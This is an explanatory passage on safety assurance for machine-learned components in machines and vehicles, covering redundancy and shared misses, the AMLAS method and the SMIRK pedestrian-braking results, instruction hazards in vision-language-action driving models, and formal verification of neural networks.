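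### A learned protective device

A learned protective device can avoid unnecessary stops. With suitable cameras, it can also cover a whole room instead of one flat area, which is attractive where people and machines share space all day.

This places a much greater burden of proof on the maker. The device is at level A1, so every miss counts against the integrity level, and the maker must reassess the function after retraining the network. The robot-arm prototype shows that such proof is still a long way off. Its developers' calculation aimed only at PL b, two levels below PL d, and even then relied on the doubtful assumption that misses are independent.

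A certificate for such a device may also cover less than a buyer expects. An assessor could confirm that a camera's computer runs its network with the reliability of PL d, because existing standards apply to that hardware and its basic software. The network could still miss a crouching worker every time. Buyers should check who issued the certificate and whether the stated level applies to the complete function of detecting a person and stopping the machine. The certificate should also name the software version and the permitted distances, lighting, clothing and postures. Buyers should be wary if it gives an integrity level but no detection rate for those conditions.

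Until TS 22440 provides requirements, assessors largely rely on their own judgement to decide which extra tests are enough. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same detector, so the buyer also needs the test report. EU law places further duties on makers of learned safety components.

### Assistance without credit for risk reduction

A maker can avoid this proof by using AI only as an assistance function. Beckers explains that German test bodies have written a test principle for such functions, GS-BAU-70. It covers systems that help people operate stationary or mobile machines, or that counteract operators' mistakes. An assistance system formally contributes nothing to the required risk reduction, so a maker may use it only in addition to existing safety functions. A camera that warns an excavator driver about people behind the machine could be such a system.

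The system must still be reliable enough for its purpose, create no new hazards, and make its function and limits clear to the operator. GS-BAU-70 contains no technical requirements specific to AI, but Beckers advises developers to consider the typical ways AI fails and warns that publicity about AI may lead operators to expect too much.

For outdoor machines with no practical alternative, this arrangement can bring a benefit years before anyone can prove a high integrity level. Its weakness is that the driver may come to rely on the camera. Suppose a driver overlooks one person in 100, the camera misses one in ten, and the two kinds of miss are independent. If the driver stays just as careful, both miss only one person in 1,000. If the driver becomes less careful and overlooks one in five, both miss one in 50, twice as many as the careful driver would miss without a camera.

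Companies can make the same mistake in a risk assessment. If they decide that a reversing excavator no longer needs a person to guide it because it has an AI camera, they are relying on the camera as a protective device, even though it has not passed the assessment for one. An auditor can detect this by asking whether the machine would still be acceptably safe with the camera switched off. Operators can also run supervised trials with the warnings disabled and compare how often drivers check their mirrors with and without them.

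### Several channels and the misses they share

A maker can also use several channels, each of which can detect people and stop the machine on its own. No single channel then needs an extremely low miss rate. If two channels each miss 1 in 1,000 encounters and their misses are independent, both will miss the person in 1 of 1,000,000 encounters.

Suppose, however, that a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause that makes both channels miss the person. These shared misses occur in 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of all encounters. The remaining misses coincide by chance in 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081 of encounters. In total, both channels miss the person in about 1 in 9,900 encounters, roughly a hundred times more often than if their misses were independent.

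| Share of each channel's misses that both have in common | Both miss about one encounter in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 91,000 |
| 10% | 9,900 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 |

If the two channels share 10% of their misses, halving each channel's miss rate only halves the combined miss rate. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% lowers the combined rate by a factor of nine. A third channel hardly helps if it also misses the cases that the first two both miss.

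Training data are one reason two networks can miss the same person. Networks with different designs can both fail to recognise crouching workers if the developers trained them on the same images and nobody in those images crouches. The labels can cause the same problem. If the people who labelled the images did not mark anyone half hidden, both networks learned to ignore such people. TR 5469 also describes a second, simpler network trained on the output of the first to predict how far that output can be trusted. This monitor may miss the same things as the network it checks.

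Fog and glare can make both channels miss the same person, even if neither channel influences the other. Low sun can overexpose two cameras that point in the same direction, and fog weakens the light that reaches them. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each channel misses 9% of people, and that each misses only 0.01% in clear air. Each channel then misses the person in about 1 in 1,000 encounters overall. Even if the channels' misses are independent within each condition, both miss the person in about 1 in 12,000 encounters, nearly all of them in fog.

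TR 5469 lists ways to make channels more diverse, such as using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors, computers and types of AI. Different computers mainly protect against hardware faults, while different sensors and data address the fog and the crouching worker. Separate teams alone are not enough. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

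To measure dependence, engineers run both channels on the same labelled encounters and count how often they miss the same person. In one million encounters, for example, each channel might miss 1,000 people, with 100 of them missed by both. If the channels failed independently, only one double miss would be expected. The shared portion of each channel's misses is therefore 10%. Engineers should also count separately for fog, glare, darkness and unusual postures, because a low overall figure may come from a test set with little bad weather.

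Engineers can learn almost nothing about dependence from small tests. In 10,000 encounters, each channel would miss about ten people, and only about one of those people would be missed by both. To show with 95% confidence that the shared portion is below 1%, engineers need about 300 misses by one channel, none of them shared by the other. If a channel misses one person in 1,000, this takes about 300,000 encounters. Engineers can collect misses faster by choosing hard scenes or creating artificial fog, but the shared portion they find then applies only to that mixture of scenes.

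The maker also has to decide what happens when the channels disagree. If either channel can stop the machine, most false alarms from either one cause a stop. If both must agree, false alarms become rarer, but a miss by either channel lets the machine continue. With 10% of misses shared, requiring agreement would make the machine fail to stop for about 1 person in 530, which is worse than with one channel alone. Protective systems therefore normally let either channel stop the machine. This choice is harder on a motorway, because braking for a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash.

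### The dispute over driving software and sensors

Developers of automated cars disagree about how many separate parts their systems need. Tesla and Wayve favour a single large network. The argument for this design is that a fixed list of objects leaves out information. A planner that receives only "pedestrian, 1.2 metres per second" cannot take into account that she is looking at her phone, whereas a single network can learn to use such cues. But separate modules are easier to test, and engineers can add checks such as Waymo's validation layer.

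Whether a check is independent depends on where it gets its information, not on how many networks the system has. A validation layer can reject a trajectory that crosses a pedestrian's path only if its input includes the pedestrian. If it relies on objects found by the main perception network, it will miss any pedestrian that network misses. A single network backed by an emergency-braking system with its own radar could therefore be better protected against a missed pedestrian than a chain of modules that all depend on one list of objects.

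The dispute about sensors matters more for shared misses. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with radar and lidar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree. He has a point about false braking, but a disagreement is also a warning that one of the sensors may be wrong. A car with only cameras loses that warning when glare affects all the cameras facing the sun. Radar works in glare and is much less sensitive to fog than cameras are, but it distinguishes objects less precisely.

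A camera-only car can compensate for poor visibility by slowing down or stopping, as a careful driver would, but it must recognise in time that it can no longer see well enough. NHTSA began investigating this problem in October 2024, after four crashes in which Tesla cars with the company's supervised driving software entered areas with glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

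## Specifying, training and measuring the learned component

Once designers have given a learned component a safety task, they need evidence that it performs the task well enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for collecting this evidence in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Car makers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI.

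Both documents start from hazards and risk targets already set for the whole vehicle, and neither specifies a minimum level of performance. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed product requirements, so each company has to make its own safety argument. Two companies could follow the same document while one accepts a detection rate of 93% and the other requires 99.9%.

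In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a car simulator. They published the software, 185 GB of images and all 34 documents that AMLAS requires. SMIRK's radar detects an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects anything that looks too different from the training data. If the object also passes a simple plausibility check, the car brakes with full force. Because the results date from 2022, they are weak evidence of what current detectors can do, but few other projects have disclosed every step.

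### From a hazard to a testable requirement

SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The team's hazard analysis found that the component could cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by making the car brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a miss as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake after a miss but can do almost nothing about sudden full braking.

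In the scoping stage, engineers write down what the component must achieve, whatever technology it uses. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Engineers cannot test a network directly against this requirement, so in the next stage they translate it into measurable ones. Within 50 metres, for example, the network may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images. Within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images and must place the pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. Further requirements cover variation in size, appearance and upright posture, but not people who are sitting or lying on the road.

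This translation goes wrong when a number has no connection to the risk target. Hawkins and colleagues mention 93% accuracy only as an illustration, but Borg and colleagues adopted the figure for SMIRK. Borg and colleagues confirmed in trials that the braking worked at that accuracy, but they did not derive the figure from an acceptable number of crashes. A reviewer can identify such a figure by asking how many more people the car would hit if the accuracy were 90%.

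A requirement can also be too broad to test. SMIRK's network must perform as required in every situation within its ODD, which no finite test can confirm. A requirement can also fail to distinguish more dangerous errors from less dangerous ones. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but a plain accuracy figure counts each as one error.

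### Data requirements

Because the training data partly serve as the specification, AMLAS demands written requirements for the data too. They cover four properties.

| Property | Example from SMIRK | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images show a road from the car's own camera position | The images come from a taller vehicle or another country |
| Completeness | Pedestrians appear at 10 to 100 metres, from all angles, standing to running | Nobody runs in the rain |
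| Balance | The data represent both sexes and different ages fairly | One group dominates the average |
| Accuracy | Boxes drawn around pedestrians are at most 10% too large | Labellers skip people who are half hidden |

Missing combinations are easy to overlook. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a network has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven types of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations. A dataset with plenty of rain and early mornings may still contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain at dawn. Engineers can find such gaps by counting the images in each combination, but only for the conditions they thought to list.

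Whether data are balanced depends on what they are compared with. Children and young adults make up 23% of Sweden's population but 12% of the pedestrians killed there. Borg and colleagues based their mix of pedestrians on the deaths, with extra women, so children make up 12.5% of SMIRK's data. Matching the population would have required almost twice as many children.

Wrong labels affect both training and testing. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels together instead of by majority vote. Teams can estimate their own label error by having a second group relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels. SMIRK's simulator supplies exact outlines, but in one image the labelled box was much larger than the visible part of the person, probably because of a single stray pixel, so a reasonable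 detection counted as false.

### Training and held-out data

AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers train and adjust the network on the first and compare candidate versions on the second. The third is for verification, and the developers must not see it. The people who collect it should look for realistic ways to make the network fail, such as several difficult conditions at once.

If the network fails on the verification data and the developers retrain it on those images, it may handle them correctly without having improved on similar ones, so the developers then need new verification data.

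Test data can also resemble the training data too closely. Neighbouring images in a video are almost identical, so if a team splits them at random between training and test sets, the test partly measures how well the network has memorised its training images. A sharp drop in the detection rate on a new street or a different day is a warning sign. Borg and colleagues kept each video sequence together when they divided the development data, and used different simulated people in each data set. The training data contained two men and one woman in various office and casual clothes, and the verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from another company ran the verification.

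But every image still came from the same simulator and showed the same kind of road and light, with little variation apart from moving clouds. A script had placed every object in the scene that was not a pedestrian. The team had to add images of cylinders before the network could tell people from simple shapes. SMIRK's data don't cover the bins, signposts and statues found on real roads.

### Results on the verification data

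The table shows how SMIRK performed on 208,884 verification images, first with the pedestrian network alone and then with the anomaly detector added.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
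| Groups of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all its requirements, but the last row casts doubt on this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of five-image groups, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate of 2.3% is within the table's limit but exceeds the one in the written requirement.

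The first row also needs careful reading, because the calculation divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images that show a pedestrian within 80 metres, the complete component's detection rate is 98.0%.

The anomaly detector brought false detections below the limit, but within 80 metres it added 2,762 misses while removing 307 false detections, or about nine misses for each false detection removed. That tradeoff can make sense in a car whose driver can brake for a missed pedestrian, but it would be hard to justify in a robotaxi, which has no driver to do so.

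Most of the misses added by the anomaly detector were of the construction worker. The network alone missed him in 54 images, compared with 2,600 once the detector was in place. Over all distances, the complete component missed him in 3.8% of images, about 30 times the rate for the businesswoman (0.13%). Within 80 metres, he accounted for almost nine in ten misses. Nearly all misses of the child occurred beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer apply, although Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group.

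The published results label these groups "males" and "females", but each group contains a single figure, so the results cannot show whether the difference comes from sex, clothing or something else. The most likely explanation is that the anomaly detector rejected the construction worker as unfamiliar because its training data included none. That omission matters because road workers are among the people a car on a country road is most likely to meet.

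### Misses per image and per encounter

A car does not have to recognise a pedestrian in every image, but it must recognise her in time to avoid hitting her. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian in 95% of the images that show one, and the car hits her only if the network misses her in ten images in a row, which takes one second at SMIRK's ten images per second. How often the network misses ten in a row depends on how its misses are distributed across the images.

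| How the 5% of misses are spread | Ten misses in a row in about one encounter in |
|---|---|
| Independently over all images | 10 trillion |
| 5% of people missed in half of their images, the rest in 2.6% | 20,000 |
| 4% of people missed in every image, the rest in about 1% | 25 |

The first result is 0.05 to the tenth power. In the last row, the 4% might be people in wheelchairs or people bending down. If a report gave only the rate per image, all three networks would look equally good.

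SMIRK's misses also cluster. If the pedestrian network's misses had been independent, about 3 of its 152,395 five-image groups would have contained two or more, but 201 did. For the anomaly detector, the expected number of such groups under independence was about 560, and the actual number was 3,499.

To measure performance per encounter, engineers first define when an encounter begins and when it is too late to avoid a collision by braking. For a car travelling at 70 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in the road, SMIRK starts checking images four seconds before the collision would occur, at a distance of 78 metres. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 27 metres to stop. That leaves 51 metres, or about 26 images, in which to trigger the brakes. If SMIRK triggers them in time, the encounter is a success even if the network missed the pedestrian in several images. Otherwise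 the encounter counts as one failure, however many images the network missed, and even if it recognised the pedestrian in the 27th.

Counting this way makes the sample much smaller. SMIRK's verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 scripted walks. Even if the system had triggered in time in every walk, this would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 600. And because all the walks involve the same three figures, they provide very little evidence of how the system would respond to a fourth. Engineers should therefore calculate uncertainty from the number of different people and places as well as the number of encounters.

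The same count is then needed for each subgroup the hazard analysis identifies, such as children, wheelchair users and people in work clothes, and for each subgroup in the dark and in rain. Suppose one encounter in 200 involves a wheelchair user, and the system fails in one in 50 of these encounters but only one in 10,000 of the others. The overall failure rate is then about one in 5,000, which hides the much higher rate for wheelchair users.

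To show that a subgroup's failure rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 encounters with that subgroup and no failures. Random collection would take about 60,000 encounters to yield 300 with wheelchair users, so it is better to seek out or stage those encounters. The team can then calculate the overall failure rate by weighting each subgroup's rate by how common that subgroup is. It should also publish the results for each subgroup, because readers cannot recover them from the overall rate.

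### From the test set to the car

A network that performs well on stored images may fail in the vehicle if the computer is too slow or other components handle its output incorrectly. The deployment stage therefore tests the complete system. SMIRK's network took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, within the 100 milliseconds available, although this was in the simulator.

Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, direction and pedestrian. They chose 25 that together covered every pair of values, then ran each again with small random changes. In the original 25, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started so close that even immediate braking was too late. The car never braked for the simple shapes the team also tested.

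These results are good, but the sample is small. If the 50 pedestrian runs were independent random encounters, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of cases. Four of the original 25 also used the businessman from the training data.

SMIRK's design widens the gap between images and encounters, because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the system treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. Repeated images normally give a system several chances to recognise a pedestrian, but in SMIRK a single wrong rejection before the car starts braking rules out all later chances.

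Borg and colleagues could not show that any of this carries over to a real car, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in one. All simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature, and the car stood still while the team recorded the training and verification images. The team expects the requirements to remain largely valid for a real vehicle, with the biggest changes in the data and deployment stages. They also relied on testing alone, because they considered methods of mathematical proof too immature for a network of this size. The resulting argument covers one component, and a safety case for the whole car would have to include it alongside many others.

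### Vision-language-action models

SMIRK's network extracts one narrow piece of information from an image. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes images and ordinary-language instructions and outputs the vehicle's motion. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) study SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its only sensor and can also comment on its driving in words.

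Instructions create a hazard that SMIRK does not have. An instruction to reverse is harmless in an empty car park but may be fatal if a child is standing behind the car. Yu and colleagues therefore extended the usual hazard analysis. For nine driving situations, including overtaking, turning round and stopping at an intersection, they listed what could happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. They also listed safe instructions and their expected outcomes, which an ordinary hazard analysis leaves out.

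From this they developed two safety-case patterns, which are argument templates with gaps for the details of a particular system. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A developer needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless. It could even be dangerous, for instance if a passenger saw smoke and the car refused to pull over.

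The patterns organise an argument but do not supply its evidence. Yu and colleagues do not report how often SimLingo accepts or rejects instructions, and they leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. To measure this, a team would have to label each instruction together with the scene, because neither is safe or dangerous alone. Testing twenty instructions, each in five wordings, in ten scenes for each of the nine situations would already require 9,000 cases.

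Some of the requirements used for SMIRK have equivalents for such a model, while others lose their meaning.

| Requirement | Can engineers write and test it? |
|---|---|
| Stop before a pedestrian in the lane | Yes, from the car's motion, per encounter |
| Respond within 100 milliseconds | Yes |
| Respond alike to equivalent wordings of an instruction | Yes, for a fixed list of wordings |
| Recognise 99.9% of pedestrians | Only if the model also outputs the objects it detects |
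| Reject every dangerous instruction | No, because nobody can list them all |
| State the real reason for braking | Not with current tests, because a plausible comment need not match the cause |

The fourth row matters most for finding faults. If the car slows near a crossing, engineers cannot tell from its motion whether the model recognised the pedestrian or merely learned to slow at crossings. They need further tests, such as the same scene without the crossing, to find out which.

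Restricting the input can make the requirement about dangerous instructions testable. If passengers can choose only from a dozen commands, such as "pull over" or "change destination", the maker can define when the car must refuse each one and test those conditions. Passengers lose the free conversation that makes these models attractive, but the maker no longer has to predict everything they might say.

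## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

The developers of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, relied on testing alone. Tests show how a network responds to the inputs that engineers tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including untested ones, provided engineers can specify the set.

Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. The engineer supplies a network, a set of inputs and a set of safe outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that the network produces a safe output for every input in the set. For example, it might try to prove that the network never commands acceleration when the car ahead is 10 to 20 metres away and both cars are travelling at 10 to 15 metres per second. The verifier may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in the set that leads to an unsafe output) or stop without an answer.

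### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network controls a car's brakes. Its input x is the number of metres by which the gap to the car ahead falls short of the desired gap, from −2 (too large) to 2 (too small). Its output y is the braking in metres per second squared. Both neurons are of the common ReLU type, which replaces negative values with zero:

- h₁ = max(0, x + 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
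- y = h₁ − h₂

The engineers want to prove that braking never exceeds 2.1. The simplest method computes an interval for each value in the network from the intervals of its inputs. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Since x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. This doesn't prove the limit, because the upper bound of 3 is greater than 2.1.

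The true range is 0 to 2. The interval bounds are loose because they treat the two neurons as independent. h₁ reaches 3 only when x is 2, but h₂ is then 1, not 0. In a deep network, this looseness can grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with straight lines in x, which keeps track of the shared input. Over the whole range, h₁ is never above 0.75x + 1.5, and h₂ is never below 0.75x − 0.75. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives an upper bound of 2.25 for y. This is much closer to the true maximum, but still above 2.1.

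Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the input range. When x is between −2 and 0, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 2, h₁ equals x + 1 and h₂ is at least x − 1, so y is at most 2. Together the two cases prove the claim.

With intervals alone, the engineers would have had to split the input's range into ten pieces. Doing the same for five inputs would give 100,000 combinations, and an image has thousands of inputs. For larger networks, verifiers therefore often split the problem by whether a neuron is active or zero, but each split can double the number of cases, and no known method is fast for every network.

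*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines. This matters even in the small example, where a slope of 0 or 1 for the line under h₂ would have raised the bound back to 3.

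### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace its large lookup table. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong left". In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds and others took days, while a few did not finish.

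Such checks are now much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. The tools proved 139 claims and found counterexamples to the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the tasks.

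A counterexample does not always mean the network has a dangerous fault. One property requires that the network never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Violating this property could cause a needless turn, but not necessarily a collision.

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition that runs verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Its main track grew from 16 groups of tasks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, or 94%. The table shows its results in five groups.

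| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about a network. VGG16 is about a hundred times larger than the traffic-sign networks, but some of its tasks allow a change to only one pixel. The traffic-sign networks classify 82% to 96% of German test images correctly, yet no tool proved any of the claims about them.

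Developers can train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

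Verifiers can also be wrong. Judges can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple way to check a claimed proof. The tool ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 tasks on one type of image network, where the winner managed 123. ACT may be exceptionally good at these tasks or may contain an error, and the tasks were not designed to show which. Even α,β-CROWN received a penalty for one answer in a group of tasks with hidden counterexamples. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately. Until then, a company should at least confirm important results with a second, independent verifier.

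Many verifiers model networks using exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's computer rounds at every step, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold on the vehicle. Engineers also have to verify the compact network installed in the car, rather than the larger one they derived it from.

### Following a controller over time

Each command changes the network's next input, so a proof about one decision does not cover a whole journey. To cover several seconds, a verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds. It bounds every command the network could give for that set, then every state the machine could reach by the next control step (the reachable set), and repeats the calculation. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for that period.

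Every step can make the calculated range wider than the true one. If each step adds 1%, the range is about 1.6 times its true width after 50 steps. At 10% per step, it is 117 times its true width, and the verifier can no longer rule out a collision even if the controller is safe.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 control problems. The times below are for tools that model the controller as updating at fixed intervals.

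| Machine | Hidden neurons | Claim | Time for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 | Keeps a safe gap for 5 s | 0.5 to 3.2 s |
| Simplified car | 1 layer of 500 | Reaches a target state within 10 s | 7 to 11 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 3 layers of 64 | Reaches and holds a set height within 5 s | 33 s or 58 min, depending on the tool |
| Docking spacecraft | 2 layers of 256 | Obeys a speed limit that gets lower as it approaches its target, for 40 s | No proof |

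None of the controllers has more than about 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs, so they are tiny compared with the networks that drive robotaxis. The tools solved essentially the same problems in 2025 and 2026, although one became several times faster on some problems.

The cruise-control proof also covers a fairly gentle situation. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, and the one in front slows at about 2 metres per second squared. The controller receives distance and speed as exact numbers, with no camera involved.

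For the drone, one tool divided the possible starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. Another succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of each starting value to a hundredth of its original width. Training can also speed up these proofs. One tool took 412 seconds to prove that a simple robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal. It took only 2.3 seconds once the robot's developers had trained a controller on whole sets of states instead of single ones.

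The safety of VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend, depends partly on how the pilot responds, which a check of the network alone would not reveal. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending towards it. At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the advice keeps the aircraft at least 100 feet apart vertically, even if the pilot always chooses the least helpful permitted response. At 22.5 feet per second, the proof holds only for a pilot who chooses the middle response. At 25.5 feet per second, simulations found separations below 100 feet even with that pilot.

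### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachable sets cover only a fixed number of seconds, but a certificate can cover unlimited time by reducing a proof about the whole journey to a condition on each step.

A barrier function B assigns every state a number that is negative on the safe side of a boundary and positive on the unsafe side. For a warehouse truck approaching a wall, B could be the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. If the truck can brake at 2 metres per second squared, then B = v²/4 − d, where v is its speed and d is its distance to the wall. At 2 metres per second and 3 metres from the wall, B is −2, so the truck can still stop in time.

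When B reaches zero, the truck must brake at the full 2 metres per second squared to keep B from rising. The verifier must therefore prove that the network commands full braking at every combination of speed and distance where B is zero. If the network does this and the truck starts with B below zero, the truck never hits the wall, however long it drives. Engineers need a margin because the controller reacts only at intervals, and at 2 metres per second the truck covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A barrier function can also correct commands during operation, but here engineers use it only to prove safety before release.

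In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) express the goal for emergency braking in the same way. Engineers define a set of states that the car can handle, and must prove that braking from any of them keeps the car within that set.

A Lyapunov function proves that a machine settles at a target state, such as a drone hovering in place. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and its value must fall at every control step. The energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl behaves this way. To check a learned controller, the verifier must show that each step lowers the function's value from every state in the region being checked, except the target.

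Finding a suitable function is often harder than stating the condition, so developers commonly train a second network to serve as the certificate. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data and try again. *Hyperlyve* (2026) divides the state space into the regions where such a network behaves linearly and checks each one. Its method lists these regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools, but the paper proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, so large cases will probably remain difficult. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that interval bounds are often useless over large regions and replaces them with bounds on how sharply the function can curve.

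These proofs also depend on a model of the machine. In the VNN-COMP drone task, a small network approximates the drone's motion in two dimensions, so the proof applies to that approximation. The simplified car model in Sasaki and colleagues' comparison allows for an acceleration error of only 0.0001 in the model's units. A wet floor or worn brakes could easily cause a larger error, and the proof would then no longer apply.

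### Why a proof about pixels is not a proof about pedestrians

Engineers can specify a set of distances and speeds but not the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so image verification usually starts from one photograph and allows each pixel to change slightly. The resulting set contains a vast number of images, but they all look almost the same to a person. A proof about this set does not cover the scene after the pedestrian steps to the side, because many pixels then change by far more than the set allows.

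The sets of inputs that a proof covers can be narrow. In a VNN-COMP benchmark of indoor robot images, the winner proved 93 of the 100 claims, but the claims allow for camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A wheeled robot's camera moves much further than that whenever the robot crosses a joint in the floor.

Stability is also different from correctness. If a network misses a crouching worker in a photograph and in every slightly altered version of it, a verifier can prove that the answer is stable, even though the worker is still in danger. Faster verifiers cannot remove this difficulty, which Rueß and Burton trace to the open environment, where nobody can specify the right behaviour in every possible set of conditions.

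### Three ways to make part of the problem provable

One response is to verify only the planner. Its input is a list of objects with positions and speeds, so engineers can state the permitted ranges as they did for ACAS Xu. They might prove that the planner always stops for a pedestrian less than 20 metres ahead. This proof assumes that the list is correct and complete, so the vehicle can still hit a pedestrian whom the perception system misses.

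Another approach models the camera with a generator, a network that produces images from a few numbers. Developers train the generator and connect it to the network they want to verify, so the verifier can work with those few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. In one VNN-COMP task, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. Two of the generator's inputs give the aircraft's position and heading, and two more vary the surroundings. The best tools proved 59 of 60 claims that the steering stays close to a simple formula, and found a counterexample to the remaining one.

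In a harder task, one network generates images of a car at a chosen distance, and the task is to check whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The winner proved 8 of the 21 claims and refuted 12. Both tasks assume that the generator can produce every relevant image the real camera might deliver. If the generator's training data contained no images with low sun or people on the taxiway, the proof probably does not cover those conditions.

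Engineers can also write a contract between perception and planning. The contract might require perception to place every pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position and never to lose one for more than three images in a row. The verifier then has to show that the planner is safe for every error within those limits. The proof allows for imperfect perception, but it does not cover errors outside the limits, such as a position that is wrong by two metres. Engineers still need statistical evidence of how often such errors occur.

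### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to set a limit that the next error will stay within with a known probability. Suppose engineers measure the largest position error in each of 999 pedestrian encounters, and the worst is 1.8 metres. If the next encounter comes from the same mixture of conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 errors, so it has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 1.8 metres. The engineers can write 1.8 metres into the contract as the error limit, with a probability of at least 99.9% that the next encounter stays within it.

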